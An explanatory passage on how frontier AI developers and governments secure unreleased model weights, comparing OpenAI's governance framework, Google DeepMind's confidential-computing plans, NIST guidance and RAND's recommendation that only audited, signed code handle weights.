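OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption in storage and transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, multi-factor login, approval by several people, and physical security. It also describes default restrictions on outbound traffic from running models. It doesn't mention attestation or a rule that only approved code may decrypt the weights. The framework says its list is incomplete, so OpenAI may still use such a rule. Approval by several people could apply to changes to a key server's approval rule, but the framework doesn't specify which actions need such approval.

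According to elsiejang1's explainer *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from 2024, listed TPUs with confidential computing at its highest security level, where people generally could not access the weights. Google's TPUs still lacked the feature in late 2025.

US government guidance had gaps too. According to elsiejang1, the National Institute of Standards and Technology last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped its first AI chips with the feature, so the guidance doesn't cover them. A US programme to export complete AI systems to allies requires measures to secure the models but had not specified what the hardware must do. RAND recommends that only audited and signed code be allowed to handle the weights, but neither OpenAI's framework nor the training thresholds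 require this.
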